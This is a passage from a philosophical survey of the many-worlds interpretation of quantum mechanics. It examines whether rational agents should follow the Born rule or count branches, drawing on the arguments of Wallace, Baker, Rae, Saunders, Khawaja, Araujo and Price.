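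Mandolesi also derives a contradiction from a case in which a successor who saw "up" and one who saw "down" both hold $100, and each can perform an erasure that leads to the same final state. If both performed their erasures in the same universe, a single unitary transformation would turn two perpendicular states into one, which is impossible. A defender can answer that the proof never needs both erasures at once. In the argument for equal weights, the "up" successor holds the $100 in game A and the "down" successor holds it in game B, and the agent plays only one of the games. This answer avoids the contradiction but doesn't explain how anyone could erase the records in either game.

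Even if erasure is possible, an agent may dislike it. Removing every trace of a bet could take a great deal of work, and the agent would have to lose its own memory of the result. Wallace treats the agent as indifferent to erasure by definition, because a reward includes everything the agent cares about. Mandolesi points out that Wallace's argument for reward availability uses "reward" differently. There, a reward is something like an envelope of cash, which can always be handed out, but an agent that minds branching or erasure doesn't have the same reward just because it holds the same cash.

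The richness axioms also assume more precision than real acts have. Quantum states spread, so a realistic state has a tiny component in almost every macrostate, including some in which the envelope meant to contain the agent's payment is empty. An actual payment therefore reaches the agent in branches with nearly all the weight, but not in every branch.

Mandolesi shows why this matters with a bet on an electron prepared with spin "up". The bet pays $1,000 if the result is "up" and costs the agent $1,000,000 if it is "down". The agent should accept if the preparation is perfect, but any real preparation also leads to some "down" branches, perhaps with a total weight of one in a trillion. Under the Born rule, the possible loss counts for a millionth of a dollar. But an agent without the Born rule has no evident reason to ignore the successors who lose a million dollars, and it might refuse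 the bet.

Solution continuity rules out this refusal, since the agent would accept the perfect version of the bet. Wallace based that axiom on the limited precision of physical agents, but Mandolesi thinks this limit could equally lead the agent to compare whole ranges of similar acts, most of which include the loss. The agent might also notice that every act, including doing nothing, produces tiny branches of every kind, and give up ranking acts.

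### Baker's charge of circularity

The reason for ignoring small weights also matters to the definition of a branch. Baker (2006), in *Measurement Outcomes and Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics*, first argues that the weights must apply to branches. He imagines an experimenter who connects a detector to a gun, so that "up" kills him and "down" leaves him alive. With equal amplitudes, half the weight belongs to a branch in which he has no successor, so the weights can't measure how much he cares about each of his successors, or how likely he is to become each of them. The experimenter can still care about a branch in which he is dead, as people do when they write wills. But if the weights apply to branches, we must know what the branches are before we can assign the weights.

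Everettians use decoherence to identify the branches. If we include the measuring device in the surroundings, the state after the measurement is

a|up⟩|E₁⟩ + b|down⟩|E₂⟩.

The two states of the surroundings are almost perpendicular, but not exactly. Let F₁ and F₂ be exactly perpendicular states close to E₁ and E₂, so that E₁ = cF₁ + sF₂ and E₂ = sF₁ + cF₂, with c close to 1 and s close to 0. The full state is then

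ac|up⟩|F₁⟩ + as|up⟩|F₂⟩ + bs|down⟩|F₁⟩ + bc|down⟩|F₂⟩.

Without the two middle terms, we would have two cleanly separated branches. If s is 0.001, those terms have a combined weight of one in a million. Physicists usually ignore them because the Born rule makes them improbable. Wallace can't give this reason, because his theorem is supposed to establish the Born rule. It also begins with agents who receive payments in different branches.

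Baker considers three ways to justify the approximation. The first is to call the middle terms extra branches with low probability, but this assigns probabilities to branches before establishing what the branches are. The second is to call them improbable parts of the two main branches, but on this view only whole branches have probabilities. The third is to say that the state is so close to one with two clean branches that the difference doesn't matter. Baker answers that physicists treat nearby quantum states as similar because they give similar statistics, which again assumes a connection between weight and probability.

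Wayne Myrvold suggested a possible reply to Baker. A branch of weight zero doesn't exist, so its probability is surely zero. Since nobody can prepare a quantum state exactly, a usable theory must give similar predictions for states that we can't tell apart, and this would make very small weights negligible. Baker objects that a branch with a tiny weight does exist, and that we can't assume many worlds is a usable theory when its ability to make predictions is the point in dispute.

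Wallace replies in his 2012 book that the approximation doesn't depend on probability. Branches are patterns in the quantum state, and a small change in the state should make little difference to its large-scale patterns. Adlam and Barandes report that he regards components of minute amplitude as a "trick of the light" rather than robust structures. They ask how small an amplitude has to be for this to apply. When we treat a slightly flattened planet as a sphere, we can compare what Newton's theory predicts we would observe with and without the approximation. They argue that many worlds makes no definite predictions about observations until we connect amplitudes with probabilities, so we can't make the same comparison.

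Mandolesi adds that a fixed threshold would be odd, because a world just above it would drop below it after the next measurement divided its weight. And if small weight justifies ignoring branches before we have any probabilities, we don't need Wallace's theorem. Everett had already shown that, as measurements accumulate, the total weight of the branches whose frequencies deviate from the Born rule by more than a given amount tends to zero.

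Wallace's reply is plausible for heavy branches, since a component with a thousandth of the amplitude hardly changes the pattern. It is less plausible for light branches because, as Mandolesi notes, much heavier branches can interfere strongly with them. Wallace cannot disregard the light branches, because his theorem requires the agent to care about every branch with a weight above zero.

Another possible reply is to accept the circularity. Someone who starts with the Born rule can use it to identify the branches, and can then prove that a rational agent follows the Born rule. Baker replies that this gives someone who holds none of these beliefs no reason to adopt them all. The agent in the running example, however, already bets by the Born rule and wants to know whether it can continue, so a proof that its practice is consistent is of some use to it. But such a proof doesn't show that every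 other translation is irrational.

### Rae's extra postulate

Rae (2008), in *Everett and the Born Rule*, locates the hidden assumption in measurement neutrality. He compares two machines. The first releases one ball at a time, through an upper exit three times as often as through a lower one. Adding a second box that sends each upper ball out through one of three further exits doesn't change this ratio. Measurements with collapse work this way, so the extra apparatus makes no difference.

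The second machine releases a black ball and a white ball together, and somebody draws one of them at random. If we add a box that replaces each black ball with three black balls, the chance of drawing black rises from 1/2 to 3/4. Rae thinks that many worlds is like the second machine, because every result occurs and observers are uncertain only about which result they will see. If so, measurement neutrality is a substantial postulate that Everett's theory doesn't supply.

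In Wallace's 2009 proof, measurement neutrality is a corollary, so Rae's doubt applies to the axioms behind it, above all to branching indifference. Rae's comparison itself assumes that each ball has an equal chance of being drawn. He grants that heavier balls might be easier to pick out, but says that someone would have to build this into the machine.

Rae then argues that the Born rule is inconsistent with the Schrödinger equation. Alice sets the angle of a magnet, which fixes the amplitudes for "up" and "down", and sends Bob a series of atoms. Bob doesn't know the angle, but he can use the Born rule to estimate it from the proportion of "up" results. After N atoms there are 2ᴺ branches, one for each sequence of results. Apart from special angles that allow only one result, the same sequences occur at every angle, and only their weights differ. Rae concludes that Bob's state within a branch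 can't depend on the angle, although Bob is supposed to have learned it.

The example contains no real inconsistency. Bob bases his estimate on his count, so if he has recorded 75 "up" results out of 100, he will make the same estimate whatever the true angle is. The same would be true if only one world existed. But the example raises a harder question for a believer in many worlds, which is why Bob should treat his own count as evidence when some version of him records 75 "up" results at almost any angle.

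### Learning from frequencies

The agent faces the same question about its conversion. It believes quantum mechanics because experimenters have observed frequencies that match the Born rule. If it adopted a translation on which branch weights have nothing to do with what it should expect or care about, those frequencies would no longer support quantum mechanics over a theory with different weights, and the agent would lose its main reason for changing its model of the world. The evidential problem, as Greaves and Myrvold call it, is to explain how such frequencies can still be evidence.

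Their 2010 approach starts with an agent who isn't sure which theory is true, and who may give some credence to theories with branching and some to theories without it. As March describes it in *Is the Deutsch-Wallace Theorem Redundant?*, the agent has a single "quasi-credence" function that covers both kinds of theory. On the assumption that a theory is true, the agent gives a result the value p if that theory says the result has chance p in a single world or occurs in branches of weight p. The agent then updates these values on the results it sees, using the ordinary rules of probability.

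Suppose the agent compares two hypotheses about an atom, one on which "up" has weight 0.36 and another on which it has weight 0.5. It measures 100 atoms prepared in the same way and finds 36 "up" results. The first hypothesis gives any sequence with this count a value of 0.36³⁶ × 0.64⁶⁴, and the second gives it 0.5¹⁰⁰. The first number is about 53 times the second, so the agent's confidence in the first hypothesis relative to the second rises by that factor. More generally, if the order of the results doesn't affect the agent's values, and the agent hasn't ruled out the relevant hypotheses in advance, its quasi-credence concentrates on weights close to the observed frequency.

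According to Jansson, Greaves and Myrvold think a believer in many worlds can take it as a basic part of the theory that squared amplitudes are the right weights, and will then be no worse off than believers in other versions of quantum mechanics. They don't claim to prove that these weights are right. Wallace accepts their position as a fallback but thinks his theorem does better.

### Whether the theorem is redundant

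In 2014, Richard Dawid and Karim Thébault argued that the theorem is of no use to observers who learn from frequencies. March presents their argument as a dilemma. Some observers live in deviant branches, where the frequencies don't match the Born rule. According to the theorem, they should still bet by the Born rule, but their evidence supports betting differently. Observers in the other branches see frequencies that match the Born rule, which already gives them good reason to bet by it, so they don't need the theorem.

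James Read answered the first half of the dilemma in 2018 by arguing that observers in deviant branches will stop believing the many-worlds theory, so the theorem will no longer apply to them. March thinks this doesn't work if believing a theory means being certain of it, because someone who starts out certain and updates by the usual rules can never become less certain. Defining belief as a high degree of confidence leads to further conflicts between the theorem and what the evidence recommends.

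March's solution is to read the theorem as a statement about conditional credence. An agent's credence in a result, assuming that many worlds is true and the quantum state is ψ, must equal the result's weight in ψ. An observer in a deviant branch can satisfy this requirement and still conclude from the evidence that many worlds is probably false. They would have to keep betting by the Born rule only if they had ruled out every rival theory in advance, and evidence can't change the mind of anyone who does that, whether their theory is many worlds or another.

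Read, and later Harvey Brown and Gal Ben Porath, largely accepted the second half of the dilemma. They thought the theorem could matter only to an agent with no statistical evidence for or against many worlds, and such an agent would be very hard to find. March replies that the theorem also makes the Born rule a prediction of the many-worlds theory. Observed frequencies can show how it is rational to bet without showing which theory they support. If many worlds makes no prediction about frequencies, no frequencies can confirm it or count against it.

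March argues that Greaves and Myrvold's approach doesn't fill this gap, because they use "branch weight" in a different sense from Wallace. Wallace defines a branch's weight as its squared amplitude and has to show that it should guide choice, whereas Greaves and Myrvold define it as what guides choice and have to show that it equals the squared amplitude. Observers could notice that the two have matched in past experiments, but they would need a further inference to extend the match to kinds of experiment that nobody has performed, which the Born rule also covers.

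The difference could affect which theories scientists work on. March imagines a community that counts matching frequencies as evidence for Bohmian mechanics but for no other version of quantum mechanics. Its members would probably put more effort into developing that theory than people who thought the same frequencies supported many worlds equally well.

This defence gives the theorem a purpose but doesn't make its premises more secure. If an agent can reasonably reject diachronic consistency or erasure, the theorem doesn't yield the prediction. March also grants that one could add the Born rule to the many-worlds theory as a separate postulate, which would make the theorem unnecessary, but says that most Everettians want to add nothing to the quantum formalism.

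### Expecting the same frequencies in future

Adlam and Barandes argue that a believer in many worlds can't postulate the Born rule, derive it or infer it from experience. They reject a postulate because branches and observers aren't basic ingredients of the theory. Similarly, they say, a chemist who had derived the existence of tables and chairs from a theory of chemistry couldn't then add an axiom that they are all yellow. They reject a derivation because premises that don't mention probabilities can't support a conclusion about them.

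Adlam and Barandes's objection about learning from experience concerns the assumption that the future will resemble the past. In a single world, this assumption could be true, and science can't proceed without it. In the many-worlds picture, nearly every possible series of future results follows every series of past results, so what observers have seen makes no difference to which futures lie ahead of them. Adlam and Barandes say that regular patterns matching the Born rule continue in only very rare branches. One could add an axiom that "we" live in one of those branches, but it would have to mention particular observers, and no observation could support it.

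Baxter (2026), in *Does Probability Require a Single History?*, defends the postulate in reply. He proposes that squared amplitudes are the objective probabilities of the records that an observer's future selves will carry. Every record with a weight above zero exists, so these probabilities don't concern whether a record exists. He compares this to dealing the four aces to four players. Someone is certain to receive the ace of spades, but each player has a one-in-four chance of receiving it.

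Baxter replies to the point about tables and chairs that a chair's colour is a physical feature, which the underlying physics already determines. His postulate interprets the weights that the quantum state already provides as probabilities, without changing any physical feature of a branch. He adds that theories with collapse also postulate the Born rule, and that selecting one result doesn't explain why the probabilities have the values they do.

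He also asks what Adlam and Barandes mean by "rare". Suppose a measurement has two results, A with weight 0.9 and B with weight 0.1, and an experimenter repeats it 100 times. If we count every sequence of results equally, fewer than one in a trillion have A occurring between 85% and 95% of the time. But those sequences have a combined weight of about 0.94. As the number of measurements grows, their share of the count approaches 0 and their combined weight approaches 1. So sequences that match the Born rule are rare only if we count every sequence equally, and we don't have to count that way just because every sequence occurs.

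On this view, Bob's evidence is that he recorded a particular sequence, not that the sequence exists somewhere. Two theories can agree that every sequence occurs but give different probabilities that he would record that one, so he can use his record to choose between them. The same law then supports his expectation that future frequencies will also match the Born rule.

Baxter answers the claim that past frequencies can't support expectations about the future, provided his postulate makes sense. The analogy with cards gives it only limited support. The four players are different people before the deal, and only one deal takes place, whereas the later observers all continue the life of one earlier observer. Baxter acknowledges the difference but thinks probability requires only that each later observer have one record, while Adlam and Barandes think it requires something to select a result.

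An agent that accepts Baxter's postulate can keep its evidence for quantum mechanics without relying on Wallace's axioms. But Baxter doesn't offer a theory of rational choice, and his postulate doesn't settle whether the agent should value a future with several actual outcomes the way it used to value a gamble.

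## Counting branches instead of weighting them

Baxter pointed out that sequences matching the Born rule are rare only if we count every sequence equally, and he denied that we have to count that way. But an agent that cares about all its successors might think that counting them equally is the obvious way to treat them. According to the branch-counting rule, an act is worth the plain average of the utilities in the branches it leads to. If an act has n branches with outcomes x₁ to xₙ, then

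V = [u(x₁) + u(x₂) + … + u(xₙ)] / n.

In branch counting, weight matters only because a branch of weight zero doesn't exist and so isn't counted. People have reinvented this rule many times. Wallace thinks Neil Graham, a student of the physicist Bryce DeWitt, may have been the first to propose it, in 1973.

### Equally real people

Suppose an agent measures a particle's spin, producing one branch with the result "up" and weight 0.9, and another with the result "down" and weight 0.1. Afterwards, two people remember being the agent. Neither can detect the weight of their own branch, so neither has any reason to care about it, and it is hard to see why the agent should care about the weights before the measurement.

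Khawaja's *Conquering Mount Everett* objects, as Price does, to discounting pain in light branches. The agent's successors have equally rich nervous systems in every branch, and their nerves respond to injuries in the same way. Vaidman, who calls branch weight a measure of existence, says that a neutron with a tiny measure moves exactly as one with measure 1 does. Life in a light branch must also feel the same as life in a heavy one, or we would notice when our own branch split and lost weight. So an agent that objects to pain because of how pain feels should object to it equally in light and heavy branches. But an agent that follows the Born rule may have to inflict unbearable pain on millions of successors in light branches to benefit a handful in heavy ones.

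Khawaja argues that accepting many worlds does not commit anyone to weighting suffering by amplitude. In the theory, amplitudes only determine which branches exist and affect how the quantum state changes over time, and Khawaja holds that neither role has anything to do with how much a person's suffering matters. Greaves and Papineau can still take it as basic that weights guide choice, but Khawaja thinks the example of pain makes this very hard to accept.

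### Agreement with the old preferences

The branch-counting rule agrees with the agent's old preferences on sure outcomes. If every branch contains $50, the average utility is the utility of $50, however many branches there are. (An agent that added up utilities without dividing by n could fail this test, because it might prefer $50 in many branches to $100 in a few.)

The rule conflicts with the agent's old preferences over gambles. On a utility scale from 0 for nothing to 100 for $100, the sure $50 is worth 40, as before. A payment of $100 on the result with weight 0.1 used to be worth 10, so the agent would have kept the $50. Counting makes the payment worth 50, so the agent now takes it. A payment of $100 on the result with weight 0.9 falls from 90 to 50.

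The agent is therefore indifferent between betting on the heavy result and betting on the light one. If the light result paid a dollar more, the agent would bet on it. No attitude to risk could explain this, because both cautious and bold agents used to prefer a 90% chance of $100 to a 10% chance of $101.

### A second split

A harder problem appears when branches split more than once. Suppose an act pays $100 on "up" and nothing on "down", with one branch for each, so the act is worth 50. Later, somebody in the "up" branch measures another spin, which splits that branch in two without changing anyone's reward. Two of the three branches now contain $100, so the act is worth 66.7. An agent that values a sure $70 at 60 should therefore choose the $70 if it counts branches before the second split, and the act if it counts them afterwards.

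The agent could also raise the act's value by arranging more measurements. If the winner's branch split into nine, the act would be worth 90.

Wallace's first reply to branch counting is that it puts agents in conflict with their future selves. The winner has $100 whether or not the second measurement takes place, and so doesn't care about it, but the earlier agent cares a lot. A branch counter would want winners to measure spins and losers to avoid measuring them. Wallace makes the same objection to a rule that the philosopher David Albert proposed as a joke, under which a branch counts for more if the agent is fatter there. An agent following Albert's rule would want its lucky successors to gain weight and its unlucky ones to diet, and might hire minders to make sure they did.

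In Wallace's proof, the rule can't satisfy both diachronic consistency and branching indifference, the requirement not to care about branching that changes no reward. Rejecting only branching indifference doesn't help the branch counter much, because a winner who averages over successors will be indifferent anyway, since they will all have $100. The winner could agree with the earlier agent by including the loser in the average, but would then be choosing partly on the basis of a branch it can't affect.

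One version of counting avoids the conflict by dividing importance equally among the results of each measurement, so that "down" gets one half and the two later "up" branches get a quarter each. The act is then worth 50 however often the winner's branch splits. Saunders calls this the equi-outcome rule in *Branch-counting in the Everett Interpretation of quantum mechanics*, and notes that a 2019 paper by McQueen and Vaidman showed that it would allow faster-than-light signals. The rule also gives up the original reason for counting, because a person in one of the later "up" branches is as real as the person in the "down" branch but counts for half as much.

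Khawaja's solution, Indexed Branch-Counting, counts the branches that exist when the agent observes the result. He describes two cases with the same branching. In the first, the agent looks at the first result before the second measurement, and its credence in "up" beforehand should be 1/2. In the second, the agent keeps its eyes closed until both measurements are over, and its credence in "up" should be 2/3. Khawaja compares this with the view that Sleeping Beauty's credence should depend on how often she wakes.

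Each case now has a single answer, but an agent that valued bets this way would take the act over the sure $70 if it planned to keep its eyes closed, and decline it if it planned to look. Khawaja chooses the moment of observation because we can test a theory's predictions only when we observe a result. He extends the idea from beliefs to other benefits by counting when the agent receives a payoff and uses it up. This works for a snack but is hard to apply to money that lasts for years, because its owner keeps branching while spending it.

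### Whether there is a number to count

Wallace's second reply is that decoherence doesn't define a number of branches. Araújo (2018), in *Probability in two deterministic universes*, illustrates this with the Stern–Gerlach experiment, which sent silver atoms through a magnet onto a glass plate. Atoms with one spin landed on the left and atoms with the other on the right. The plate records many distinguishable positions, so we might count a world for each. A more modern version scans a hot wire across the beam and registers only whether an atom hits it, so we might count only two worlds. Araújo then imagines an apparatus with a plate on the left and a wire on the right, which would seem to create more worlds with the left-hand spin than with the other, although all three devices measure the same thing.

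The rule needs only the share of branches with each outcome, which can be definite even when the total number of branches isn't. If a finer division split every branch into a thousand, the shares would stay the same. Even a rough share might be enough. If every reasonable division put between 45% and 55% of the branches under "up", a payment of $100 on "up" would be worth between 45 and 55, and the agent should prefer the sure $70. But if the share could be anything from 10% to 90%, the rule wouldn't determine which option to prefer.

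Araújo's hybrid device suggests that the range could be wide. Rae compares the branching structure to turbulence in a fluid and says that fluctuations in the branching would make even the statistics of measurements unpredictable. But nobody knows how wide the range is. Araújo knew of no attempt to calculate the number of worlds in even a remotely realistic model of a measurement.

Khawaja argues that a rule for forming beliefs can survive vagueness in whatever it refers to. The chances we assign in statistical mechanics depend on the assumption that the universe began in a state of low entropy. There may be no exact boundary for "low", but we don't conclude that people should ignore those chances. An agent could similarly have an imprecise credence covering the whole range of possible shares. Alternatively, we could accept a claim about what the agent should believe only if it holds on every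 acceptable definition of a branch. The agent would then not need an exact credence, but Khawaja thinks it still shouldn't generally follow the Born rule, because the counts don't rise and fall with the weights on any of these definitions.

This answers the objection that counting makes no sense, but it may give the agent very little advice. The comparison with statistical mechanics also works only if shares of branches are about as stable as ordinary chances. Moving the boundary for "low entropy" presumably has little effect on the chance that a gas will spread through a room, whereas changing the detector might greatly change the share of "up" branches.

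Whether vagueness makes the preference irrational is a separate question. Wallace allows that a rational strategy can be an ideal that real agents only approximate, but he says that nothing approximates caring about the number of branches. He also argues that if a physically impossible strategy could be rational, the rational strategy for a trader would be always to buy shares that are going to rise. This comparison is less damaging than he intends, because it is sensible to want shares that will rise, and the trader's only difficulty is not knowing which they are. If branches had a definite but undiscoverable number, caring about it would also be sensible, though useless in practice.

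Wallace makes the stronger claim that there is no fact about how many branches there are. If he is right, a preference for more winning branches has no content when acceptable ways of dividing the quantum state into branches give different answers about which option has more of them. The preference would still have content when they all give the same answer, and his argument doesn't show that this never happens.

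This also doesn't show that the agent should adopt the Born rule instead. Wallace says that weighting branches equally is at best a desirable feature of a strategy, and he sees no reason for an agent that can't do so to reject the second-best option. The agent could accept this and still ask why the Born rule is second best. Rae, by contrast, thinks probability can enter Everett's theory only if every branch has equal weight, so he concludes that the theory is false if the disorder among the branches makes counting chaotic.

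### Branches of equal amplitude

Saunders thinks we can count branches if we choose the right units. His main objection to the usual way of counting is that a slight change in the quantum state can make the result jump. Suppose a detector produces one number of branches when it measures an "up" atom and another when it measures a "down" atom. If it measures a superposition, it produces both sets. The ratio of "up" branches to "down" branches is the same whether "down" has a weight of one half or one in a trillion, and changes only when the weight is exactly zero. But no experimenter can align two devices perfectly, so the weight is never exactly zero, and in practice the ratio doesn't depend on the atom's state.

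In *The Everett Interpretation*, Saunders (2021) presents a dilemma for branch counting. If we include branches of zero weight, the count ignores the quantum state, and if we leave them out, a tiny change in amplitude can change the count enormously.

His alternative follows a method that Ludwig Boltzmann used in 1877. Boltzmann wanted to count the microscopic states of a gas, which form a continuum, so he divided the range of possible states into cells of equal volume and counted the cells. The size of a cell is arbitrary, but it does not affect the ratio between two counts, apart from rounding.

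Saunders groups the decohering parts of the quantum state into what he calls branches, each with the same small amplitude τ. Because the branches don't interfere, their squared amplitudes add up, and N branches have a combined weight of Nτ². The ratio between the numbers of branches with two different outcomes therefore equals the ratio between the outcomes' weights. In the measurement with weights 0.9 and 0.1, branches of weight 0.001 number 900 for "up" and 100 for "down". If each branch instead has a weight of 0.0001, the numbers are 9,000 and 1,000. In both cases, the average utility over branches equals the Born-weighted sum.

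This also removes the problem of the second split. If "up" and "down" have equal weight, each contains 500 of the larger units. The later measurement sorts the 500 "up" branches into two groups of 250. Half the branches still contain $100, so the act is still worth 50, and the agent takes the sure $70 whether it counts branches before or after that measurement. Saunders can also accept branching indifference, which for him means only that the agent shouldn't care how a fixed number of branches with the same reward are sorted into visibly different groups.

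An obvious objection is that choosing units of equal amplitude already assumes that weight should matter. Someone who doubts this will ask why a heavy part of the state should count as 900 branches and a light part as 100. Saunders concedes that the objection has some merit, but replies that amplitude is part of the structure of the quantum state, unlike, say, the number of four-leaf clovers in each branch.

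Araújo objected that a different way of measuring the size of a state would give a rule based on some other power of the amplitude. Saunders answers that only the usual measure, which gives the squared amplitude, fits with the notion of perpendicular states, without which we might no longer be talking about quantum mechanics. He relies on Deutsch's symmetry argument to explain why branches of equal amplitude should be equally probable, so he gives an agent unconvinced by the Deutsch–Wallace theorem no independent reason to follow the Born rule. Ridley (2025) objects in *Many Retrocausal Worlds* that the equal-amplitude rule follows neither from Saunders's view of probability as frequency nor from the core postulates of quantum mechanics.

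Khawaja objects that decoherence already determines what the branches are. Parts of the state count as separate branches when the interference between them is small enough. Different thresholds for interference give different numbers of branches, but no threshold makes those numbers proportional to the weights. Saunders's groups have equal amplitudes but don't correspond to any consistent threshold, so it's unclear in what sense they are branches.

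Khawaja also doesn't see why a rule for beliefs must vary smoothly with the quantum state. Whether a state has a definite energy is a legitimate physical question, and an arbitrarily small change in the state can change the answer from yes to no. This is a fair reply to the claim that jumps are always unphysical. But an agent choosing between bets can't tell a weight of zero from a weight of one in a trillion. If every real act leaves some weight on every outcome, as Mandolesi argued, then a rule that counts every branch with nonzero weight will make even the sure $50 a bet, because its value will depend on how many branches don't contain the money.

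### Khawaja's arguments from accuracy and exchangeability

Khawaja gives two further arguments for counting. The first assumes that credences should be as close to the truth as possible. A standard way to measure the error of a credence is to square its distance from 1 if the claim is true, or from 0 if it is false. Take the agent that keeps its eyes closed until there are two "up" branches and one "down" branch. If its credence in "up" is c, the total error across the branches is

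2(1 − c)² + c².

At c = 1/2 the total is 0.75. Its minimum is about 0.67, at c = 2/3, which is the share of "up" branches. For any share of "up" branches, the credence with the smallest total error equals that share.

A follower of the Born rule will object to adding up the errors without weighting them. If we first multiply each branch's error by its weight, the total is smallest when c equals the weight of "up". Khawaja anticipates this objection and defends the unweighted sum with his argument about pain, so the calculation can't persuade anyone who rejects that argument.

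Khawaja questions branching indifference and Wallace's other axioms on the same grounds, and several philosophers have doubted them for separate reasons. If an agent knows what will happen to each of its successors, it can choose the act that does them the most good in total. Khawaja sees no reason for it to obey an axiom that would lead to a worse total. Wallace would answer that an agent can't know how many successors it will have, so this argument, too, depends on how we treat the vagueness of that number.

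The second argument uses exchangeability, the principle that our credences should depend on how many times each result occurs, not on the order. Khawaja considers every way of assigning observers to the n branches. The number of observers who see each result is always the same, so he thinks the agent should treat all these assignments alike. This gives the agent a credence of 1/n in being on any particular branch. Exchangeability is plausible for coin tosses because we know of no relevant difference between them. But the agent does know of a difference between a branch of weight 0.9 and one of weight 0.1, and the dispute is about whether that difference is relevant.

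Khawaja supports both arguments with an analogy. Someone who examines a symmetrical die normally has a credence of 1/6 that it will land on three. If they learn that half of the next ten rolls will be threes, their credence in a three on the next roll should rise to 1/2. He thinks believers in many worlds are always in this position, since they know in advance how often each result will occur across the branches.

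He thinks that if counting is rational, the many-worlds interpretation has a serious problem with its evidence. He isn't recommending counting as a way to live in a branching world. If we count every sequence equally in Baxter's example of a hundred measurements with weights 0.9 and 0.1, almost none of them contain the heavier result about 90 times, which is how often real experimenters see it. An agent that counts branches should therefore regard the results as strong evidence against the many-worlds interpretation, which was its reason for counting. It could avoid this by using weights to judge evidence and counts to make choices, but it would then have to explain why the two should use different measures.

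### Universes made of copies

Adrian Kent imagined a universe where the number of worlds is always clear. As Araújo describes it, the inhabitants live in a deterministic computer simulation that belongs to an advanced civilisation. A wall has a button and a list of whole numbers, each paired with a reward. If 1 is paired with the first reward and 2 with the second, pressing the button produces one copy of the world with the first reward and two with the second.

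Araújo proves a version of the Deutsch–Wallace theorem that covers both Kent's universe and quantum mechanics. Every outcome has a coefficient, which is a number of copies in the first and an amplitude in the second. The value of a game is the price at which the agent would either buy or sell a ticket for it. Araújo assumes that a game with the same reward in every world is worth that reward, that better rewards never make a game worth less, that the values of separate rewards add up, and that small changes in a game have small effects on its value. These assumptions imply that the agent values a game by multiplying each reward by some probability and adding the results, but they don't determine the probabilities.

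The first assumption excludes an agent that dislikes branching in itself. Such an agent would pay less than $50 for a ticket that pays $50 in every world and would charge more than $50 to sell one, so the ticket would have no fair price. Araújo calls this irrational, especially where branching is unavoidable. But the gap between the two prices may only mean that the agent cares about something other than the money. People want to be paid for putting up with noise, for example, and few people would call that irrational.

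Two more steps determine the probabilities. The first is an axiom that a game's value doesn't change when two outcomes swap both their coefficients and their rewards. Outcomes with equal coefficients must then have equal probabilities. The second is to split outcomes with larger coefficients until all the coefficients are equal. How to split them depends on the physics.

Suppose the coefficients are 1 and 2. In Kent's universe, an outcome with two copies splits into two outcomes with one copy each. This gives three equal outcomes, so the original two have probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3. In quantum mechanics, splitting preserves the sum of squared amplitudes. An amplitude of 2 therefore splits into two amplitudes of √2, and each of those splits into two amplitudes of 1. This gives five equal outcomes, so the probabilities are 1/5 and 4/5, as in the Born rule. A hypothetical theory that preserved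 the sum of cubes would give 1/9 and 8/9.

The same principles of rationality thus lead to counting copies in Kent's universe and to the Born rule in ours. An agent that would count copies in Kent's universe needn't count branches in ours. But the theorem doesn't refute Khawaja, because the axiom about swapping outcomes implies that only coefficients and rewards matter, and Khawaja thinks the number of successors matters too. In Kent's universe, the coefficient is the number of successors, so the two can't differ.

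Araújo also applies the two theories to the problem of the second split. In both universes, an agent makes a measurement with two equal coefficients and repeats it only if the second result occurs. Kent's universe ends with three worlds, one of which has the first result, so that result has a probability of 1/3. In many worlds, the first result has half the weight, and repeating the measurement after the second result doesn't change that.

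Araújo concludes that rationality doesn't require diachronic consistency in every branching universe. In Kent's universe, the second measurement creates an extra person who receives a reward, and Araújo thinks an agent should definitely care about that. An agent in that universe who knew about the second split would value the act in the earlier example at 66.7 from the start and would never choose the sure $70.

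Sebens and Carroll argue that an agent that counts like this can be led to accept bets that together guarantee a loss. After the first measurement, but before it sees the result, the agent has a credence of 1/2 in each world and accepts a bet that wins €3 in the first world and loses €3 in the second. After the second world splits in two, it has a credence of 1/3 in each of the three worlds and accepts a bet that loses €4 in the first world and wins €2 in each of the others. It therefore loses €1 in every world. Araújo replies that an agent that knew the second world was going to split would have refused the first bet.

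This requires the agent to count ahead, and Kent's universe may go on branching forever. Araújo suggests that the agent count only the branching it can foresee. He compares this to grandparents who divide an inheritance among their children according to how many grandchildren each has given them, without guessing how many great-grandchildren will follow. The compromise works less well in many-worlds, where a great deal of branching happens every second and nobody can say how much.

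Araújo reverses Kent's universe to find a closer match for quantum mechanics. The simulation starts with many identical worlds, and a measurement gives different results to different groups of them. If there are four worlds at the start, two get the first result and two get the second. Another measurement in the latter pair then gives each of those two worlds a different result. The first result still has half the worlds, so counting gives the same answer before and after the second measurement, and diachronic consistency holds.

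Araújo thinks the many-worlds interpretation resembles this reversed universe, because branching doesn't increase the number of particles or the amount of energy, and the total weight stays the same. Someone persuaded by the argument about pain could reply that they care about people, not particles or energy. The reversed universe contains four people throughout, each of whom sees one series of results, but the agent in the running example believes there is one of it before the measurement and more than one afterwards. It could accept Araújo's comparison more easily if it believed, as Saunders and Wallace once proposed, that all the later people already exist before the branching.

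## Preferences about the whole set of branches

Weighting branches and counting them both start with how good things are inside each branch and average the results. Price argued in 2008 that a rational agent needn't do either, because it may care about how things go across all the branches together, which such an average need not capture.

### Price's argument

Price starts from the view that decision theory covers how agents should pursue what they care about, but not what they should care about. His only restriction is that what they care about must be real. People can rationally care about their own comfort, a stranger's health or a forest they will never visit.

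In the many-worlds picture, the quantum state of the universe and all its branches are real, so an agent can have preferences about the branches as a whole. In the running example, it can compare a future with $50 in every branch to one with $100 in half the branches by weight and nothing in the rest, and prefer one because of how the money is distributed.

Price then points out that the Born-weighted translation is itself a preference of this kind. It ranks whole quantum states, and an agent that knows which state each act produces has no uncertainty left to manage. An agent that ranks whole states differently wants something else and would get less of it by following the Born rule, so it hasn't misapplied the rule. Price concludes that the Deutsch–Wallace argument can't rest on rationality alone. He adds that the argument's supporters can hardly dismiss preferences about whole states, since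 the supporters themselves require an agent to be indifferent between acts that produce the same state.

Price argues that setting such agents aside as oddities would assume what the theorem was supposed to prove, because we would have to exclude everyone whose ranking of whole states differs from the Born-weighted one. The Everettian could reply that decision theory is also of little use to someone who cares only that something or other happens tomorrow, and the rest of us use it anyway.

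Price thinks the argument has no counterpart in a single world. Someone who bets on a coin there can care about winning and about losing, and can be unsure which will happen, but only one of them happens, so no real whole contains both. The nearest equivalent would be a person who cares about chances for their own sake. Price sees two differences between that person and a believer in many worlds. The believer can't treat the other branches as optional, because they are central to the theory. The branches also contain more of what people already care about, such as other people's pleasure and pain, whereas a bare chance is something "only a metaphysician could love".

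### The swimmer and the seven children

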